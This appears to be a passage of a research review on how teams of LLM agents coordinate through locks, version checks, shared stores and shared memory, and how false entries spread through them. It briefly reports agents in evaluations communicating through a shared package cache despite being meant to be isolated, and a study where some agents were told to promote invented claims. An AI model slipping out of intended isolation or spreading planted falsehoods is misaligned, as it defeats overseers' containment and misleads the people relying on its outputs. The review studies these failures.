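A simple explanatory model shows why adding agents helps so little when they all need the same lock. Suppose one agent needs T minutes for a task and holds the lock for a fraction f of that time. Only one agent can hold the lock, so each finished task uses up fT minutes of it. The team can therefore finish at most 1/(fT) tasks per minute, compared with 1/T for one agent working alone:

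speed-up ≤ (1/(fT)) / (1/T) = 1/f

The speed-up also can't exceed the number of agents. If an agent needs the lock for 15 seconds of a ten-minute task, the fraction f is 0.025 and the speed-up limit is 40, so the lock shouldn't hold back a team of 20. If the agent holds the lock while deciding what to do, and so keeps it for four minutes, f is 0.4 and the limit is 2.5.

By this calculation, Cursor's 20 agents would have worked at the speed of two or three agents if each held the lock for a third to a half of its working time. But Lin doesn't report how long they held it, and agents that crashed while holding the lock would have slowed the team further.

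Each task had its own lock, so Carlini's agents could hold one for an entire task without blocking the other agents. The number of separate tasks limited the team instead, with hundreds in the test suites but effectively only one in the kernel.

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (Mao, Gu et al., 2026) calls the time that agents spend waiting for others or redoing their work "bubbles". Cursor's agents lost time mostly by waiting, while Carlini's lost it mostly by redoing work.

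| | C compiler | Cursor's shared file |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 16 | 20 |
| Independence of tasks | High for the tests, low for the kernel until the split with GCC | Not reported |
| What a lock covered | One task | The coordination file |
| Common failure | Several agents fixed the same kernel bug | Agents waited for the lock or misused it |
| Model | Claude Opus 4.6 | OpenAI models, probably GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2 |

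Neither case was a controlled comparison. Carlini doesn't report a run without lock files, or one with a single lock for everything, and Cursor changed several things between versions. The lock design is a plausible reason for the difference, but the projects and models may have mattered too.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an experimental feature for running a team of agents with a lead. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the lead creates a shared list of tasks, each marked pending, in progress or completed. An agent can claim a pending task once the tasks it depends on are completed, and a file lock prevents two agents from claiming the same task at once.

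The software manages this lock, so agents don't have to release it themselves. However, they sometimes fail to mark a task as completed, which blocks every task that depends on it. The locks also apply only to claiming tasks. Anthropic warns that two agents editing the same file will overwrite each other's work, and advises giving each agent its own set of files. It suggests starting with three to five agents, with five or six tasks each.

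### Waiting, restarting or repairing

Unlike the two company reports, *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a controlled comparison. The researchers paired each of ten office and server-maintenance tasks with a second task that would interfere with it. Two agents worked on each pair, with ten trials per method. The result counted as correct if it matched what the agents would have produced by working one after the other.

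| Method | Speed | Tokens | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 1.00 | 1.00 | No parallel work |
| No coordination | About 1.5 | About 1.0 | Only 13% of trials were correct |
| Locks | 1.04 | More than 1.0 | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Optimistic concurrency | 0.93 | 1.83 | 0.95 restarts per trial |
| Notify and repair | 1.4 | 1.15 | An agent misjudged a notification in 5% of trials |

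A deadlock occurs when two agents are each waiting for something the other holds. Agents tend to start by reading a lot, and in this test each one locked everything it read so that no other agent could change it. If A and B have both read the whole price table, A can't update supplier 12 until B gives up its lock, and B can't update supplier 31 until A does. The program has to stop one of them, undo its work and make it start again.

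Database programs have used locks and optimistic concurrency for decades, but their operations usually take milliseconds. An agent may think for minutes between reading something and changing it, so locks last longer and restarts waste more work. Optimistic concurrency was slower than having agents take turns because any relevant change made an agent repeat its whole task.

The paper's own method, notify and repair, notifies an agent when something it has read changes. The agent then decides whether the change matters and, if so, redoes only the affected steps. In one test, agent A was repairing services that ran a faulty version of some software, while agent B was creating a trial copy of one of those services. B read the faulty version before A had fixed it. With no coordination, both agents reported success but the copy was faulty. Under optimistic concurrency, B had to start again, and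 the run took 63.7 seconds. With a notification, B corrected one setting and the run took 32.8 seconds. When the agents worked in turn, it took 50.2 seconds.

A and B never wrote to the same object in that test, so giving each agent its own files wouldn't have prevented the fault. But Lyu and colleagues chose tasks that conflict, which makes locks and restarts look worse than they would in a project with few conflicts. Their method also needs a way to undo almost every action. Before an agent can take an irreversible action, such as making a payment, it has to wait until every agent ahead of it in a fixed order has finished.

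Deadlocks can be even more common in larger groups. In *DPBench* (2026), five agents running Gemini 2.5 Flash competed for shared resources and deadlocked in 90% of runs. Memory made no clear difference. The agents deadlocked in 85% of runs when they could remember their last three steps, and in 90% when they could remember their last five.

*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) recommends locking before calling the model when a wasted call would be worse than a missed contribution. But that contribution can be the main reason for using a second agent. In one of the paper's tests, one agent edited something while another reviewed it, and locking and a version-based method each discarded the reviewer's change in every session.

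Under optimistic concurrency, an agent whose write is rejected doesn't have to start over. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes STORM, a system that gives every file a version number. STORM rejects a write if the target file, or any other file the agent has read, has changed since the agent read it. It then gives the agent the current text, a list of what changed and a short reservation on the file, so that the same two agents can't keep invalidating each other's work.

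They tested it on 16 Python projects whose code had been removed and had the agents write it again. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, a manager and up to four other agents passed an average of 82.5% of each project's tests. Agents that worked in separate copies and merged them at the end passed 63.8%, and a single agent passed 66.4%. The advantage over separate copies was largest in projects whose files depended heavily on one another, where the averages were 70.9% and 36.3%.

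The version checks may not account for all of STORM's gains, because its agents could also see one another's latest code and left comments explaining their changes. With the other two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro, a single agent had the higher average per project, although STORM passed more tests in total.

### Changes that don't fit together

Many teams have no common manager, as when two developers each ask their own agent to change the same program. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) replayed merges for 747 pairs of changes that agents had proposed at around the same time. Git reported a conflict for 19.8% of pairs from the same kind of agent and 41.7% of pairs from different kinds. These figures count only conflicts between overlapping edits. Changes can also merge without a conflict and still break the program, for example if one agent wrote a function that returns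 a list and the other wrote code that expects a dictionary.

Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, studied pairs of requests that seem to conflict but that a careful programmer can satisfy together. One developer might want a list sorted without regard to capital letters, for example, while another wants an option to reverse the order. On the harder pairs, where both changes affect the same code, the success rates with Claude Opus 4.8 were:

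- 62% when one agent received both requests
- 16% when two agents worked in parallel without knowing about each other
- 20% when they could also exchange messages through a shared file
- 54% when the second agent started from the first one's finished code

The agents usually sent messages about the right things, but they often read them too late or failed to do what they had agreed. Letting the second agent finish the job worked much better than having both work in parallel, and used about as many tokens. But this effectively locks the whole repository, so it saves no time.

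Even then, later agents sometimes overwrote earlier work. Showing them the edit history increased how often this happened, from 15% to 30% of hand-offs. The transcripts suggest that agents with the history compared the earlier agent's edits with their own request and treated those edits as failed attempts, whereas agents without it sometimes built on the same code.

A system could also collect each agent's plans in advance and run agents in parallel only when their plans don't overlap. *Claim Plane* (Nikolaev, 2026) tested this on 30 pairs of programming tasks, each repeated three times, with a separate model declaring which parts of the code each task would change. Both tasks succeeded in 23.3% of runs without coordination and in 50.0% with the declarations.

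But the declarations were so broad that the system made the agents take turns in 87 of 90 runs, and always taking turns also succeeded in 50.0% of runs. A more selective version succeeded in only 22.2%. In 46 of its 90 runs, it stopped an agent from editing something outside that agent's declaration. All but one of these edits were in a file that the declaration mentioned, so the planner had usually found the right file but not the right part of it.

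### CoAct and PatchBoard

Ordering 1,000 brackets twice is a more serious mistake than reading a web page twice, so *CoAct* (ICML 2026) has stricter rules for actions that change a shared or outside system. Agents must choose these actions together. They can freely use tools that don't change anything, such as a search engine, and they post short messages about useful findings in a shared memory.

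In the supplier example, A and B could look up prices independently, but they would have to agree on the order before either could place it. The agents therefore wait only when a mistake would be hardest to undo. Teams using CoAct did better than a single agent, parallel agents that didn't communicate, and agents with unstructured communication. The tests covered mathematics, web research, financial analysis, and helping users with tasks that change data. Adding more agents or using a stronger model didn't always help.

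*PatchBoard* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) instead checks each change before saving it. At the start of a task, one agent writes a schema, which lists the fields in the shared state and the values they can hold. It also specifies which fields each of the other agents may read or change. To change the state, an agent has to submit a patch, which is a list of small edits, and an ordinary program decides whether to accept it.

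Suppose A wants to lower supplier 12's price. Its patch could contain two instructions: check that the price is still €3.95, and replace it with €3.80. The program then does the following:

1. It checks that the patch has the right format and that A may edit that field.
2. It applies the patch to a temporary copy of the shared state. If the price is no longer €3.95, the patch fails here.
3. It checks that the new copy follows the schema and any other rules for the task.
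4. If everything passes, it saves the new state and records who made the change. Otherwise it leaves the state alone and records the reason for the rejection.

This would also prevent the original lost update, because B's patch would add only supplier 31 and couldn't restore an old price for supplier 12.

On ALFWorld, the household tasks used in the memory tests, PatchBoard succeeded in 84.6% of 630 runs. Flock, a blackboard system, succeeded in 61.6%, and a team built with LangGraph, a tool for designing agent workflows, succeeded in 30.8%. PatchBoard used 45,500 tokens per success, compared with 64,200 for Flock and 368,300 for the LangGraph team.

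Those results provide little evidence about simultaneous writes, since PatchBoard's published procedure calls one agent at a time. Some of the gain probably came from showing each agent only the information it needed. Success fell when the researchers removed that limit, and the smallest of the three limits they tried worked best.

A separate test looked at the checks themselves. Zhang and colleagues deliberately introduced 200 faults of each type and measured how often they got into the shared state:

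| Fault | Plain blackboard | Blackboard with structured data | PatchBoard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badly formatted data | 81% | 23% | 0% |
| Wrong field or type of value | 76% | 18% | 0% |
| Edit without permission | 68% | 52% | 0% |
| False claim | 70% | 66% | 43% |

PatchBoard also stopped 96% of runs in which agents were repeating themselves, compared with 12% and 39% for the two blackboards. But it accepted 43% of the false claims, because a false statement can follow every rule in the schema. If B misreads supplier 31's price as €0.38, the program will save it, since it is a valid number in a field B is allowed to edit.

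## Coordination through a store that agents were not told was shared

PatchBoard's agents work from a schema that lists what each may change, and the Thoughtworks agents worked in a repository that engineers had set up for sharing code. But agents can share a store without anyone telling them, for example because a developer gave ten of them the same scratch folder. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026, agents in OpenAI evaluations communicated through a shared package cache, although they were meant to be isolated from one another.

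In a much simpler case, Abrahamsson and colleagues tested whether agents that shared a store would use one another's results when no prompt mentioned other agents.

### Stigmergy

The French entomologist Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced the idea of stigmergy in 1959 to explain how termites repair a nest without a plan or a leader. At first they drop mud more or less at random. Each small heap stimulates termites to add mud in the same place, and the heaps grow into columns that join to form arches. Heylighen (2016), in *Stigmergy as a Universal Coordination Mechanism I*, gives the general principle that work leaves a trace in the environment, and the trace stimulates further work by the same agent or another.

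Paredes García (2026), in *Ledger-State Stigmergy*, breaks Heylighen's account into four parts. In the supplier example they would be:

- The agent is B, which looks up supplier 31.
- The medium is the shared price table, which keeps what B writes.
- The trace is the line "31: €3.85".
- The stimulation rule connects the trace to a later action. If A sees a price below its own best, it drops supplier 12.

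B doesn't have to address A or even know that A exists. The trace here is the work itself, like a half-built column, but a trace can also be a separate marker, like an ant's scent trail or the "in progress" label in the Thoughtworks plans.

An ant that walks over a scent trail smells it even if it wasn't looking for one, but a language-model agent can miss a useful trace in a store by not checking the store again.

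Heylighen's definition also covers an agent that responds to its own trace, so A would be using stigmergy when it rereads its private notes. To find out whether information had passed between agents, Abrahamsson and colleagues counted cross-agent reads, in which an agent reads an entry whose current value another agent wrote. (They call this "coordination" for short, but it is a weaker condition than managing a dependency.)

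### One world, step by step

Each run, which the researchers call a world, has four agents running the same model. At each step, up to a maximum of 20, an agent can list the store's entry names, read an entry, write one or submit its answer. The prompt describes the store as part of the agent's own workspace, where it can keep intermediate results to avoid recomputing them. The entries don't show who wrote them.

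These were the tasks in one world with GPT-6 Astra:

| Agent | Task | What it can work out alone | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C_B is the sum of the digits of 861298. Report C_A times C_B. | C_B = 34 | 1326 |
| 1 | Find the eighth term of 3, 10, 17, 24. | 52 | 52 |
| 2 | C_A is the sum of the digits of 659838. Report C_A times C_B. | C_A = 39 | 1326 |
| 3 | Find the eighth term of 7, 17, 27, 37. | 77 | 77 |

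Agent 0 never sees the number 659838, so it can't calculate C_A. Agent 2 has the same problem with C_B. The agents worked at their own pace, but their steps matched up closely:

1. All four list the store and find it empty.
2. Each saves its own result. Agent 0 writes C_B = 34 and agent 2 writes C_A = 39. Agents 1 and 3 both choose the name "eighth_term", so agent 3's 77 replaces agent 1's 52.
3. Agents 0 and 2 list the store again and see three names: C_B, eighth_term and C_A. Agent 1 reads eighth_term, gets 77 and notes that this is incorrect.
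4. Agent 0 reads C_A and gets 39, while agent 2 reads C_B and gets 34. Agents 1 and 3 submit 52 and 77, both correct.
5. Agents 0 and 2 list the store once more.
6. Both submit 34 × 39 = 1326.

This took just under three minutes. The extra listings followed an ordinary instruction in every agent's prompt: "check your workspace again before submitting".

The wording of the tasks made this easier. Both agents saw the names of both halves of the calculation, so agent 0 knew to look for something called C_A, and agent 2 was likely to save its result under that name. Agents in the signalling games had to develop a shared code themselves, but here the task supplied one, and the store only had to hold the numbers. Of the 615 cross-agent reads in the original study, 396 used names that appeared in the tasks.

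### Nine models in two implementations

After the original system was ready, a second researcher in the same group rebuilt it from a written protocol, without access to the original code or results. The replication in this table used the original prompts. Joint success means that the two agents that each had half of the calculation both submitted the right answer.

| Model | Cross-agent reads, original | Cross-agent reads, replication | Joint success, original | Joint success, replication |
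|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 48 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50 of 50 | Too few valid worlds | 34 of 50 | Too few valid worlds |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 26 of 49 | 7 of 28 | 12 of 49 | 1 of 28 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 45 of 49 | 42 of 50 | 15 of 49 | 8 of 50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 of 40 | 50 of 50 | 30 of 40 | 39 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 of 50 | 4 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
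| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6 of 96 | 4 of 47 | 1 of 96 | 0 of 47 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0 of 100 | 0 of 49 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 49 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

More powerful models weren't more likely to use one another's entries. OpenAI's smallest model did so in 45 of 49 worlds in the original study, and Google's Pro model never did. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in every valid world, unlike the higher-tier Sonnet 5. The two Claude models had different reasoning settings in the original study but the same setting in the replication, which found the same difference between them.

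Most of the variation came from whether agents wrote anything down. Among agents with half of the calculation, those running GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5 Nano or Haiku 4.5 saved something in every valid world of the original study. Those running Sonnet 5 did so in 9 of 50 worlds, and those running Gemini 3.7 Flash in none of 100. Agents rarely ignored entries they had seen. Across both implementations, a listing showed an agent something another agent had written in 501 valid worlds, and in 493 of them an agent then read another agent's entry.

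The researchers fixed and hashed their designs and results at several stages, so others can check that nobody changed the files afterwards. They didn't fully keep to the planned order, because the original lab ran most of its worlds after its lead researcher had seen some of the replicator's early results. The prompts and settings were already fixed by then. A follow-up experiment in November, run with both implementations, didn't have this problem.

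### Giving each agent its own store

Without the store, GPT-5 Nano's joint successes fell from 15 of 49 worlds to 0 of 49 in the original study, and from 8 of 50 to 0 of 50 in the replication. But removing the store also removed part of the prompt and three of the four actions.

The follow-up's comparison of shared and private stores is cleaner because the prompts and actions stayed the same. With private stores, GPT-6 Astra's joint successes fell from 49 of 50 worlds to none in the original and from 47 to none in the replication. Its agents still saved their halves in all 50 worlds, and they used the store more, as they kept looking for a number that could not arrive. The average rose from 5.0 to 6.2 actions per agent in the original and from 5.3 to 8.5 in the replication.

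A score of zero is expected from this design because neither agent has enough information to answer alone. The experiment confirms that there was no accidental leak elsewhere, such as in the task text. In the main study, agents also never achieved joint success in any of the 1,214 valid worlds without a cross-agent read.

### The instruction to check again

In the same follow-up, the researchers removed the words "check your workspace again before submitting" and changed nothing else in the prompt. With GPT-6 Astra and a shared store, the number of worlds with a cross-agent read fell from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50 in both implementations. Joint successes fell from 49 to 1 in the original and from 47 to 0 in the replication.

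The logs show where the exchange broke down. Each cell covers the 100 agents with half of a calculation, two from each world, with the original first and the replication second:

| What happened | With the instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| The partner never wrote anything | 1 / 3 | 71 / 76 |
| The agent listed the store after the partner wrote | 99 / 97 | 0 / 0 |
| The agent had already submitted when the partner wrote | 0 / 0 | 16 / 9 |
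| The agent was still working but didn't list the store again | 0 / 0 | 13 / 15 |

These agents all listed the store at their first step, when it was still empty. Partners that wrote to it usually did so one step later, so an agent had to list the store again to find anything. Without the instruction, Astra's agents never did.

They also wrote less. The researchers don't explain why, but an agent that doesn't expect to return to the store has little reason to save a number that is already in its own history.

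With GPT-5.4 Mini, the instruction seemed to affect only the second look. In the original implementation, removing it cut the number of worlds with cross-agent reads from 33 to 11 out of 50, but agents wrote about as often. The replication found no difference (6 of 29 worlds versus 6 of 39), but it lost many worlds to technical errors.

In the original implementation, Astra had cross-agent reads in 100% of worlds with an instruction to check again and in 2% without it. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 4% and 2%. The main results therefore describe how models behave with that instruction. A developer could also open or close this channel by accident when editing a line about careful work.

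### Failure to write or failure to read

Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash almost never succeeded together. Their agents may have been unable to use a partner's number, or there may have been no number to find. To separate these explanations, the researchers put both halves in the store before the agents started. In the world above, the first listing would have shown the names C_A and C_B, and reading those entries would have given an agent 39 and 34.

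Joint success became almost universal:

| Model | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 48 of 50 | 32 of 32 |

All four models could find a useful entry, read it and finish the calculation. Gemini 3.7 Flash had never saved its own half in the original main study, yet it always used a number that was already in the store.

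Failure to write may not have been the only problem. Putting the numbers in the store beforehand also removed the wait for a partner, so agents needed to look only once. Adding the partner's number after the agent's first listing would have tested whether Sonnet 5 and Gemini would look again.

### Key collisions

A cross-agent read isn't always useful. In the example, agent 1 saved 52 under "eighth_term" and agent 3 replaced it with 77. Agent 1 then looked for its own result, read the 77 and rejected it, which still counts as a cross-agent read. The researchers call it a key collision when two agents use the same name, or key, for different things. The example is also a small lost update, since agent 3's write erased agent 1's 52.

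Collisions were rare in the original study, where only 18 of the 615 cross-agent reads involved a key that the reader had written earlier. They were a much bigger problem in a version of the replication with different task wording. In that version, GPT-5 Nano appeared to coordinate in 17 of 50 worlds, although joint success was zero. Its agents never listed the store and instead guessed key names, often "calc" or "temp". In 61 of their 76 cross-agent reads, an agent reread a key that it had used itself and that another agent had since overwritten. Excluding such reads reduced the number of coordinating worlds from 17 to 2.

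### Excluded worlds and different wording

Agents had to send each action as a single JSON object, which is structured text that a program can read. The program stopped any agent that sent two invalid replies in a row. If a stopped agent held half of the calculation, the researchers excluded the whole world. Some of the gaps between the two implementations came from this rule.

In the replication with the original wording, GPT-5.4 lost 49 of 50 worlds because it put several JSON objects in one reply, which it had never done in the original study. The replicator had reached the models through OpenRouter, an intermediary, so the researchers sent 50 requests for GPT-5.4 Mini both through OpenRouter and directly to OpenAI. None of the direct replies had the fault, but seven of the OpenRouter replies did, or eight when the researchers left out the temperature setting, which controls randomness.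 They couldn't tell which part of the service was responsible.

These exclusions could also bias the results. In the follow-up, GPT-5.4 Mini had cross-agent reads in 33 of 50 worlds in the original implementation, but in only 6 of 29 valid worlds in the replication. The replication had rejected 173 of the model's replies, 87 of which had a write as their first action, so it was removing agents that were about to leave something for a partner. The original study also excluded ten Haiku 4.5 worlds, seven of which had already had a cross-agent read.

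The replicator had begun with a different set of prompts. These told each agent outright that the other value was not given in its assignment, and offered storage under names of the agent's choosing. They also asked the agent to look at its workspace again before submitting. Cross-agent reads were less common:

- GPT-6 Astra had them in 41 of 50 worlds, and joint success in 13.
- GPT-5.4 had them in 2 of 33.
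- GPT-5.4 Mini, Sonnet 5 and the three Gemini models had none.
- Haiku 4.5 had no valid worlds.

Haiku's result was due to the parser, the part of the program that reads the replies. Haiku often wrote text before its JSON object, and this parser rejected any reply that wasn't a single JSON value. The parser used with the original wording would have accepted 308 of Haiku's 309 invalid replies.

The different wording probably reduced sharing, since even Astra's agents succeeded much less often. But the replicator also used lower reasoning settings for the four OpenAI models in these runs, so the size of the wording effect is unknown. Reasoning settings can affect how often agents share. With the original wording, GPT-5.4 Mini had cross-agent reads in 22 of 30 valid worlds with reasoning off and in 7 of 28 at the low setting.

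### Access, use and intent

The experiment measured access directly by recording which agents wrote and read each value. These records don't establish whether an agent used what it read. For example, agent 1 read agent 3's result, 77, but its answer stayed the same.

There is good evidence that the agents sharing a calculation used each other's numbers. They succeeded with a shared store and failed with private ones, so the partner's number must have changed what they submitted. Lowe and colleagues call this positive listening.

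None of the counts measured intent. Agent 2 may have saved C_A so that someone else could find it, or just as a note for itself. Astra's agents wrote in 50 of 50 worlds whether the store was shared or private, which Abrahamsson and colleagues take as evidence against an intention to signal. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the prompts were identical and agents couldn't tell which kind of store they had. An agent that intended to signal would also have written equally often in both.

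A search of the agents' recorded reasoning is more informative. Among the 381 agents in the original study that held half of a calculation and made a cross-agent read, only 21 explicitly mentioned another party. Fourteen of the 21 ran Haiku 4.5, including one that expected a value "in the cache from another worker". None of Astra's 100 agents mentioned anyone else. Twenty of the 21 agents mentioned the other party before seeing another agent's entry, so they had apparently inferred from the task that they had a partner.

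Most likely, Astra's agents were looking up a named variable and their notes were useful to others by accident. Because information can pass between agents that don't intend to communicate, the researchers recommend separate namespaces and logs for shared stores.

Agents can behave more deliberately when they have some sign of an audience. In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026) gave five copies of a model the same eight hidden mathematical functions. Each agent could test only eight inputs per function before writing code to predict its outputs for other inputs. The prompt mentioned a shared message board but didn't describe any other agents or ask for posts. A perfect score was 1, and always predicting the average scored about 0.5.

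GPT-6 Astra's agents posted about 35 messages per run and Google's Argon 4 about 29, while Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 posted nothing. Argon gained the most from the board, rising from 0.629 without it to 0.943 with it, while Astra gained 0.104. Models that used the board to learn from others posted more when the agents had more functions in common, and least when each agent could run the most tests of its own.

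A message board is meant for other readers, so posting on one is better evidence of intent than saving a number in a scratch store. In another condition, Eichhorn and colleagues removed the board and left a note in a shared folder, in which a fictitious agent asked for data. Some frontier agents responded, even though the instructions mentioned neither the folder nor the note. But the note itself was a sign that someone else might be there, and Abrahamsson and colleagues' prompts contained no such sign. Testing intent in their setting would require varying what agents know about who can read the store.

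### A decaying store and lasting artefacts

A scent trail evaporates, but a line in a database normally stays until someone changes it. Paredes García (2026), in *Axiomatic Shared-Medium Coordination for Stigmergic Systems*, expresses the difference with a formula:

mₜ₊₁ = D(U(mₜ, aₜ))

Here mₜ is the state of the medium at time t, and U changes it according to the agent's action aₜ. D then applies the changes the medium makes by itself, such as fading or deleting old traces. In a store with no expiry, D changes nothing.

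Jones and Hauert (2026), in *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, built a store that decays. They ran three agents for 100 cycles, and the agents remembered nothing from one cycle to the next. In each cycle, they prompted each agent with "You are a curious and creative agent. Explore and play!" and told it to continue its work. Each agent could send messages, see which other agents it could collaborate with, and use a shared store, so the sharing was not hidden from the agents.

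After each cycle, the program corrupted some of the letters and digits in stored entries and messages. The chance of corruption rose with the text's age along an S-shaped curve, from about 3% after three cycles to 50% after ten. The program deleted an entry when this chance passed 95%, at around 16 cycles. To keep a piece of text for longer, an agent had to find it, read it and write it out again.

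The ten runs produced stories and invented worlds, each between 75,000 and 149,000 words long. Agents handled the store in roughly three ways:

- In four runs, they kept adding to a few large entries. They reread these often, but 38% to 52% of the text they read was corrupted.
- In four others, they mostly wrote new entries for each cycle, with names such as "cycle_47_summary", and read them in the next. Only 5% to 18% of that text was corrupted.
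- In the other two, they created hundreds of entries with descriptive names and often never opened them. The names didn't decay, so a list of names could serve as a memory even when the contents were damaged.

Jones and Hauert then looked for invented names and phrases that agents kept using for at least 20 cycles, longer than any entry could last. They excluded terms that appeared in more than one run, because models might tend to produce those anyway. Some names lasted for almost an entire run. The agents must have preserved some of their shared material by copying or rewriting it, although they could do this through messages as well as the store.

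The researchers never ran the system without decay, so they can't say whether decay caused the agents to organise their records. Without a directive such as "Explore and play!" in the prompt, agents tended to check for messages and stored entries, find none, and conclude that they had nothing to do.

Traces last much longer in SwarmWorld, a simulated world by Pal, Wang and Buehler. Envisioning's *SwarmWorld* (2026) describes hundreds of initially identical agents that build devices from materials around them and write the programs that control these devices. Later agents can inspect a device, rerun its program and build on it. At the end, the simulator removes the agents and tests whether the devices still work under disturbances the agents hadn't seen, so a device can't succeed just because its maker describes it well.

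The agents took on different roles, including explorers, builders and caretakers. Most reuse began when an agent observed an existing device, without a conversation. Agents in a shared world built a wider and more resilient range of devices than agents searching in isolation, but the isolated agents were still competitive when judged only by their single best device.

In SwarmWorld, an agent can pick up a design long after its maker has moved on, because the device is still there. Jones and Hauert's agents had to keep rewriting any entry they wanted to preserve, but they didn't have to delete old entries, because those that nobody rewrote disappeared. The store in Abrahamsson and colleagues' experiment kept its entries until the end of a run. An agent could miss a number by looking too early, but runs lasted only minutes, so the number never had time to go out of date.

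## Errors, outdated entries and access rights in shared memory

A company might keep a table of supplier prices for years. In that time, prices change, agents make mistakes, and new agents start work without knowing how the entries got there. A wrong number can easily stay in the table long after the session that produced it has ended.

### One wrong price

Suppose the prices are the same as in the lost-update example, €3.80 from supplier 12 and €3.85 from supplier 31, so the company should order its 1,000 brackets from supplier 12.

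1. Agent B opens supplier 31's page, swaps two digits and writes "31: €3.58" in the shared table.
2. Agent A reads the table, drops supplier 12 and recommends supplier 31.
3. Agent C prepares the budget. It multiplies €3.58 by 1,000 and enters €3,580.
4. Agent D writes a summary for the manager: "Supplier 31 is cheapest at €3.58. The table, the recommendation and the budget all agree."
5. A week later, B reads the page correctly and changes the table to €3.85. Nobody changes the budget or the summary.

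The company again pays €50 too much, and this time its budget is also €270 short. The summary may cause trouble the longest, because it has no date and doesn't mention supplier 31's page. An agent that later finds €3.58 in the summary and €3.85 in the table has no good way to choose between them.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces errors through 95 failed runs and finds a median of five recorded steps between the original error and the first visible symptom. Typically, an agent formed a wrong belief about the task and sent it to another agent, and the system then acted on it. In one set of runs, invented facts surfaced after a median of five steps and misread observations after a median of 8.5, though there were only ten misread observations.

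### Why repetition isn't confirmation

Agent D found the same price in three documents, but all three depend on B's single reading of one page. Suppose an agent misreads 2% of prices. If A had opened the page independently, the chance of both agents getting the price wrong would have been 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%. Because A copied the price from the table, the chance is still 2%, and it would be 2% after a hundred copies. (Even separate readings aren't fully independent if both agents run the same model and the page has a confusing layout.)

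*When Not to Write Memory* (Qi, Xu and Li, 2026) describes GovMem, a filter that tries to count independent sources instead of repetitions. It groups observations that share a prompt, a tool, some earlier text or a parent event. It also looks for evidence against each claim, then accepts the claim, rejects it or sends it to a person. In simulated cases, 59.7% of the entries accepted by a simple count of repetitions were false, compared with 4.0% of those accepted by GovMem. GovMem still accepted 96% of the good entries.

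Discussion between agents doesn't necessarily help. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave a false passage to one of three agents, none of which was told to deceive. Debate was never significantly better than a majority vote among three copies of the model that hadn't talked to one another, and on questions of moral judgement it was 7 to 12 percentage points worse. When two or all three agents had read the false passage, however, debate beat voting by up to 24 points.

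The misinformed agent disagreed with the others more often, so they had more occasions to switch to its answer. It wasn't especially persuasive, since agents who disagreed with it adopted its answer no more often than they adopted any other dissenter's.

### Two experiments on the spread of false entries

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, followed false claims through a shared store. Each run had six agents and six rounds. The agents received short documents about invented events, such as two conflicting reports of who had become head of a county board. They could read the store and propose new entries, and a rule determined which proposals were added. At the end, another copy of the model answered a question using only the store.

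The researchers ran 100 set-ups with each of four models, from Llama-3.1-8B to Claude Opus 5. These are the ranges across models for five rules:

| Rule for accepting an entry | False answers | Correct answers, where a true one existed |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 32–47% | 65–77% |
| Accept if a cited source supports it and nothing visible contradicts it | 34–45% | 62–77% |
| Let a language model judge | 19–45% | 40–78% |
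| Require two independent sources | 11–18% | 17% |
| Require a current, official source and no contradiction | 6–9% | 58–65% |

Requiring two sources kept out many false entries but an even larger share of true ones. Because the rule identified copies by their wording, it rejected every word-for-word copy of a false claim. When a second document paraphrased the claim, however, the final answer was false in 68% of cases.

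The official-source rule looks best here, but it depended on accurate labels. When the researchers labelled the paraphrased falsehood as an official document, the final answer was false 70% of the time. They also tested a rule that was given complete information about who had copied whom. It rejected every copy, but it accepted 95% of false claims that had two separate sources, because independent sources can both be wrong.

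When the store held one false entry and no true one, the model repeated the falsehood in 97% to 99% of tests. This rate is less alarming because the prompt described the entries as "vetted" and told the model to use nothing else. When the store held both a true entry and a false one, the model gave only the false answer in 15% of 160 tests and gave both answers in another 46.

Li and colleagues also tested agents that could write to the store but not read it. With Claude Opus 5, proposals fell from 8.3 to 2.2 per run, but the number of false entries barely changed (28 against 27). So in this test, most of what the agents wrote resulted from reading the store, and it increased apparent agreement but added few new false entries. The researchers wrote all the scenarios themselves, so the percentages can be used to compare the rules but not to estimate how often real teams make errors.

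*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens after the source of a false claim stops promoting it. Some agents had instructions to promote one of 540 invented claims, and the rest judged it for themselves. In every round, each agent searched a simulated web, heard from its neighbours, gave its opinion and updated a private memory. Any agent that accepted the claim also published an article supporting it, which other agents could then find.

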